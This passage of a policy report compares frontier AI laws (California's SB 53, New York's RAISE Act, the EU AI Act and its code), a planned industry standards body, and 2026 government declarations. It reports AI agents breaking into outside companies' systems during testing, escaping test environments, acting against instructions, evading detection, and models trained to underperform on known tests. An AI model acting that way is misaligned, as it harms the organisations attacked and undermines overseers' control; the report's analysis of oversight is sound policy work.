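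### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill originally differed more from California's law, but amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

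The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A company can therefore write one framework for both. New York legislators also dropped a test that would have limited their law to models costing more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

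New York's law differs from California's most in who oversees it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive reports and can write further rules. Davis Polk notes that the office and the attorney general will share enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

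The rule-making power could matter more than the larger fines. New York's office might be able to require more detail in frameworks by regulation, whereas California's legislature would normally have to pass another law. The office could, for example, require every company to state the reference point for its novice threshold. It would probably find it harder to justify choosing the threshold itself, because its power is to implement a transparency law.

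### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold or otherwise made available in the EU, and it places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the extra duties.

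Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models adequately secure. These duties apply whatever a company has promised. Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Those that don't follow it must satisfy the Commission, the EU's executive, that they have other adequate means of complying.

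The safety chapter of the code, finished in July 2025, requires much more detail than the state laws. A signatory must give its framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it must analyse four dangers and look for others. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria set out in its framework, and it must leave a margin for error.

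The table compares how much the laws decide and how much they leave to the company.

| Decision | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to cover | The law defines catastrophic risk | Four named dangers, plus any others the company identifies |
| Where to set the threshold for helping a novice | The company decides | The company decides, but the levels must be measurable and include one that the model has not reached |
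| Which safeguards to require | The company decides | The company decides, but security must at least address insiders and outside attackers other than states |
| Whether outsiders test the model | The company describes its approach | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators |
| How much risk may remain | The company decides | The company sets the criteria, which the AI Office can question |

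Each signatory has to give the AI Office its thresholds and the reasons for them, so the office can make comparisons that outsiders often cannot.

The laws also differ in their deadlines and penalties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026; duties began a year earlier |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
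| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Financial services department and attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a court could multiply the fine if a company broke its framework in several ways or with several models.

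### The advantage of a vague framework

SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises an uplift study with at least 200 participants before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If each then releases a model after a study with 50 participants, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

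In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. To rule on the allegation, a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

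California's law limits this advantage. A company can't leave out a difficult subject, because failing to publish a compliant framework is a violation. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, though it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. These rules make it riskier for a company to misdescribe a weak safeguard, but they don't require the company to strengthen it.

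Companies can also revise their commitments. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore weaken it first, and the law sets no minimum for the replacement. The required explanation at least gives journalists, customers and legislators something to challenge. The European code also requires companies to log changes and their reasons, but a revised framework must still meet the code.

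The best protection against vague frameworks is a legal duty that applies whatever the framework says. A European provider that promises only "appropriate testing" still has to test its models by state-of-the-art methods under Article 55, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. A more detailed framework may help the company by serving as evidence of compliance. But the duty protects against vagueness only if the regulator has the skill to judge whether the testing was good enough. California's attorney general has the easier task of checking whether a company did what its framework says, as long as the framework is clear.

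### Separate frameworks for legal duties

As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties under SB 53. When Anthropic published it in December 2025, the company said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and might exceed or differ from what the law requires.

The two documents cover different dangers, which is one practical reason for having both. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, all of which fall within California's definition of catastrophic risk. The policy could not easily serve as the legal framework without adding them back.

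The separation probably also protects Anthropic from liability. A company may be more willing to publish ambitious goals if missing them can't lead to a fine. OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework. The disadvantage is that people may read a company's safety promises in a document the state can't enforce. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents, so a company can't safely use the voluntary policy to claim safeguards it doesn't have.

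### Developers abroad and the code's signatories

SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a developer to companies based in California or the United States. But to fine a foreign company, the attorney general would have to show that a California court has authority over it and then collect the money. That is realistic for a company with offices or customers in the state, but much less so for a laboratory in China whose model Californians download from someone else's website.

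The EU has more power over foreign companies because it controls access to its market. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the market, though it can't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. A company that refuses to sign is still subject to the Act, but it loses the simplest way to show that it complies.

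Mistral is a signatory, although the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at the company in June 2026. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and they submit their frameworks to the AI Office but don't always have to publish them in full. The public therefore can't tell from a missing document whether a signatory has broken its commitments.

### The first European cases

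The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a revision of the Act, had postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement for general-purpose models would begin on time.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including access beyond what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can make the company switch off logs that would show what the inspectors were doing. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. If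 there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

The unit that uses these powers had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself.

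The Commission's first cases involved two such incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and days later Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

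The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

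The Commission may open a formal investigation next. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### The exemption for research

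Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act may not cover. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that Article 2 exempts pre-release research, testing and development from the Act altogether. The companies could argue that their duties under Article 55 had not yet begun.

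The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2 also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't clearly cover an agent that accidentally escapes from one.

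The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses a finished but unreleased model of this kind for everyday programming may therefore be covered by the Act, while one that is only testing the model may not be.

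The two cases could therefore turn out differently. OpenAI's incident involved an unreleased model, so the exemption is a strong defence unless the company was already using the model in its ordinary work. For Anthropic, much depends on whether each model was already on the market when the company tested it. The duties already applied when both incidents happened, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until August, and the companies might dispute whether it can punish earlier conduct.

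MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should change the Act to cover models still in testing. A broad exemption makes sense for a university group studying a harmless prototype, but it is poorly suited to agents that can attack other organisations before they are sold. California avoids part of the problem by requiring frameworks to cover internal use explicitly, but its narrow definition of an incident and its small fines limit what the state can enforce.

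### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace both state laws with a federal one. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting system, and New York's new office can do the same.

The most sweeping attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Donald Trump later signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order can't repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override those conflicting with the president's policy.

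Congress had not settled the question by the autumn of 2026. In a September press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, described Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles for legislation remained proposals.

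The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether states could add to it. If Congress copied SB 53's duties and banned stricter state rules, each company would still choose its own threshold for helping a novice, and New York's office could lose the power to ask for more detail. If it copied those duties but let states exceed them, the whole country would get at least California's level of disclosure. A federal law could also go further than either state by setting common thresholds or requiring independent tests. Companies might then reasonably want it to replace differing state rules.

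## The standards body planned by three labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would write common safety standards for frontier models. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. All three companies had earlier proposed that the US government test models or supervise the testers, and they turned to a private body when those proposals stalled.

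### Three proposals

The heads of the three labs each published a plan in the summer of 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared advanced models to aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, but now he wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his plan, the government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

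Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint under which the most capable models would eventually have to go through tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what would make this system work does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

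In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and make AI technology available to the countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

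Two weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted most of the board's members to be independent, and that the body should ideally start work before the end of the year.

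| | Amodei | OpenAI and Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Mandatory above a computing threshold | Mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Voluntary at first, mandatory later |
| Power to block a release | Yes, for the government | No, though Altman's forum could withhold technology from those who break its rules | Not at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
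| Role of the US government | Tests models itself or licenses the testers | Tests models through CAISI and leads the international forum | Oversees a body that industry mostly pays for, and helps with national security tests |

The three plans differ on what would happen if a model's safeguards failed in testing and it coached a novice in making a weapon. Amodei's plan would let the government stop the release. OpenAI's would let the developer release the model anyway, but the developer would have to publish what CAISI found and how it had responded. Hassabis's would allow the release during the plan's first stage and prevent it during the second, at least in the United States.

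The US government's actions gave the labs a practical reason to want settled rules. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-vetted partners. A company facing decisions like these might well prefer a demanding test with a known deadline.

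### From a supervised body to a private one

The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but the draft stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. A longer Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

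Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had started discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

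That fits badly with what OpenAI had argued over the summer. In its June blueprint, the company insisted that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone". In July, its chief global affairs officer repeated the point in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) and called for the federal government to lead the testing. OpenAI can fairly reply that the government declined to go first, but its summer documents are still a good statement of what a private body lacks.

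The working group had also discussed who would run SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had reportedly not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know a great deal about testing models, but Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the companies SAFA would assess.

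As far as public reports show, the companies had not launched SAFA by early December. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December that the three labs, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed another joint pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for "responsible development" followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### What gives FINRA its power

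FINRA is a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, and monitors the markets for manipulation. Its members' fees pay for it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), but its authority comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing with the public.

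The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't shut a company out of its industry on its own authority.

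Congress also created the supervisor first. It established the SEC in 1934 and four years later allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under SEC supervision. It made membership compulsory only in 1983. Hassabis expects his standards body to move from voluntary to mandatory testing "quickly", but he gives no date and does not specify how reliable the tests would have to be.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
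|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary review at first | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion of failing models from the US market, in the second stage | Not set out |
| Government supervision | Yes, by the SEC | Yes | None planned |
| Approval of outsiders or staff | Licenses securities professionals | Encourages outside auditors | Would certify auditors |

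SAFA would therefore resemble FINRA mainly in writing rules and approving professionals. A lab that failed a SAFA test could leave and release its model the next day, losing only its standing with SAFA. Hassabis hopes prestige will attract labs, but Mistral and Z.ai have gone without a safety framework since 2024 despite the bad publicity. Lost sales would be a stronger threat. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. If the government recognised SAFA's tests for that purpose, a lab that left would lose its federal customers.

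SAFA might still help without penalties if the labs are in something like a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, because reports from properly certified auditors could give each lab reason to trust the others. Such reports would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by defecting even if the others cooperate. A private body's rules would also have to comply with antitrust law without the protection that government supervision can provide.

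### What SAFA would standardise

The plan covers four subjects: testing by outsiders before release, reports of safety and security incidents, the qualifications of auditors, and how labs carry out their existing voluntary promises. Common rules on any of these would make companies easier to compare. For example, two labs might have to give testers the same access for the same length of time and publish the results in the same form.

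The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. The labs will have less influence over individual results if SAFA only sets the method and CAISI or an outside evaluator does the testing. If SAFA does both, a body that the labs created will test their models.

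Hassabis's 30-day limit would also restrict what the tests could measure. It leaves enough time for automated tests and for experts to attack the safeguards, but hardly enough for a large uplift study with volunteers in a laboratory. Tests before release also come too late for dangers that appear during development. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a review shortly before release would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's blueprint handles this problem better than Hassabis's plan because it adds periodic outside assessments that cover powerful models in internal use.

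Incident reports could fill part of the gap if SAFA defines an incident more broadly than California, which generally counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A common definition would also save companies some work, since New York and California set different deadlines. But companies would still have to send regulators any reports the law requires.

A private standard may be most immediately useful for deciding who qualifies as an auditor. According to Lehane, Illinois now requires independent verification of some of frontier developers' disclosures, and OpenAI wants Congress to require annual audits nationwide. Both need qualified auditors, but the companies being audited would control the body that decides who qualifies. A lab could oppose a strict auditor without giving strictness as the reason, by proposing requirements that the auditor did not meet. FINRA addresses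 this sort of problem through SEC review, which SAFA would not have.

### Members, outsiders and other countries

SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models, and therefore which developers must submit to tests. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This leaves a serious gap, because tests before release are the last chance to catch a danger in a model with downloadable weights. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

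Smaller companies worry that the rules will keep them out of the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes critics' fear of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to handle certification. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face the full cost of certification just as it became a serious competitor to the companies that wrote the rules.

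Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since it competes with the three labs and its safety framework scored lowest in SaferAI's comparison. That doesn't answer his objection, because a competitor may reasonably refuse to let its rivals decide whether it has complied with a rule, even a sensible one.

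The same objection makes SAFA a poor candidate for an international baseline. Chinese developers are unlikely to give an American industry body early access to their models, and European regulators can't hand over their legal duties to it. Altman's forum has more leverage because it can use access to technology, but that leverage is strongest over countries that depend on American models, and China has its own. When executives presented the idea at a G7 lunch in June, Lehane told reporters that the countries and businesses in the room were coming together around it, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept only if they and civil society helped write the standards and the results were enforceable. In September, 21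 countries and the EU made their own call for international oversight.

Regulators and labs outside SAFA's authority could still use its documents. The EU's code already requires state-of-the-art testing without specifying every method, so the AI Office could treat a good SAFA protocol as one acceptable way to comply. A Chinese lab could use the same protocol without joining SAFA. Hassabis described his plan as a "starting point" for shared international standards.

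### Speed and independence

The best argument for an industry body is that it can start before Congress acts. Amodei thinks even the current wave of policy is at least a year behind the technology. Hassabis wants to revise the tests perhaps every quarter, which no legislature could do. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators took only nine months to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979, and it still inspects their plants. But the institute has advantages that SAFA would lack. Every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs to it, and a federal regulator that can close plants backs it.

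SAFA's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, around the time the labs hope to launch SAFA. SAFA would be early only compared with a federal law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the congresswoman Lori Trahan released an updated version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, and California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs.

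Critics doubt that companies under commercial pressure will police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised it. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves anything. A weak SAFA could give Congress an excuse to delay legislation, while a good one could make legislation easier, because lawmakers could require a test that labs had already used for a year. Much depends on whether the labs support such a law once they have their own body.

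### Two other routes to a standard

The Frontier Model Forum already includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but SAFA's first round of evaluations probably would not cover Meta.

The forum's technical reports show how far those members agree. Its report on thresholds separates a model's dangerous abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A shared standard could more easily set limits for abilities than for the remaining risk, because every lab can run the same test of abilities. The remaining risk also depends on how the model is released and how well society can defend itself.

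The Frontier Model Forum found no standard figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, whereas California's law starts at $1 billion. The forum also leaves open whether companies should compare a model with what was available on a fixed date or with whatever is currently on the market, and suggests only that common practices might help. The weakness of this route is that a report surveying members' practices can accurately describe a disagreement without resolving it.

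Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offers a route that doesn't depend on agreement among companies. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. The institute sells no models, so rivals have less reason to suspect its motives than SAFA's. But its guidance isn't binding, and the institute relies on developers for access.

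A public institute is also better placed to keep tests secret, because a body run by the labs would struggle to hide its questions from them. Hassabis wants the standards body to eventually write tests that the labs haven't seen, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them without removing the dangerous ability. The labs could agree through SAFA or the forum on how to report results, and leave writing the questions to CAISI and the British institute.

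## Government declarations of 2026

Public institutes can write good tests, but only governments can require companies to take them. In autumn 2026, governments backed three declarations on frontier AI. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November. None of these texts is legally binding, so they are useful for an international baseline mainly as a record of the minimum requirements the signers would publicly accept.

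Earlier in the year, governments had been moving towards voluntary measures. MeriTalk, a news service on US government technology, contrasts the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. All three autumn texts refer to dangers of that kind.

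### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes separate requests to companies, governments and the members of the United Nations.

The signers want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. This is firmer than the Seoul commitments, which largely left outside testing to each company's discretion. But only a law can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signers did not promise to pass one.

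Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This matters to signers such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no frontier developers to inspect and would otherwise depend on what a company or a foreign government told them about a model.

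The Call makes its most ambitious request to UN members, asking them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. If a laboratory found that its unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, governments could meet through such an institution to decide what should happen before the model goes on sale. They would first need to agree where the threshold lies, require the laboratory to report its result, and give someone outside the laboratory the means to check it, all of which the Call leaves to later negotiations.

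The Finnish president's list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries in the version that the Dutch government released a day later. The extra country may be a late endorsement, since the statement remained open, or Finland may have been counted twice.

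The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, only three are based in the 20 countries whose leaders signed: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Most of these leaders can therefore influence frontier developers only through access to their markets. Von der Leyen has more power than most of them because the Commission already enforces the AI Act against companies that sell in the EU.

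### Proposals at the Security Council

Two days after the Call, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises remarks by four of the invited speakers.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for international cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He also proposed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

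Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. OpenAI's own competitor clause is more permissive than this. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts would share new vulnerabilities.

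Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, global standards for testing models, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.

A ban on using AI for biological weapons would be easy to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. For the same reason, it would add little unless it included compliance checks, which the convention lacks. It would also need to cover private individuals such as the novice. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a precedent because it obliges every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI could bind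 all UN members, including those that signed none of the autumn declarations. However, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it, and Xinhua reports no resolution from the September meeting.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of July's breach, suggested making companies share full agent traces, which record what an AI agent did. He warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies or countries. He also wanted wider use of open-source tools, which would give more people the means to defend themselves but also put more models beyond their developers' control.

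All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, but they differed on how much companies should reveal. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, Delangue's rule would give outside researchers the whole record of the attack. Amodei's rule would give governments a notice if the incident was significant enough for global security, which someone would have to decide. Defenders would learn much more from a full record, but other attackers could also learn from it how to repeat the break-in.

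### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety frameworks, did not sign it. The accord covers AI in general. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. Each addresses a weakness that outside reviewers or the summer's incidents exposed.

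| Layer | What the company should have | A weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and measures to stop models from hacking other systems | OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face |
| Internal checks | A team that tests whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's 2025 comparison scored zero on internal audit |
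| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of safety evaluations |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from the other three layers | The same reviewers found that Meta's board had no power over deployment and that xAI had no oversight body |

The accord's controls apply during training, a period that a test shortly before release would miss. The board committee could also help when managers ignore staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, a team with such a warning would report it to independent directors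 as well as to the executives.

The accord sets no common threshold at which these controls must become stricter. A company could have all four layers and still decide that a model that helps novices make weapons is safe enough to sell. It could also choose a lenient auditor, since no public body decides who qualifies.

Five days after the reports about SAFA, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The signers also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

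The administration had ruled out a stricter approach in June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government and trusted partners early access to frontier models. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. In the United States, the mandatory testing in the Call for Control would probably need an act of Congress, which is one reason it matters that the country did not sign.

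### The Paris Declaration

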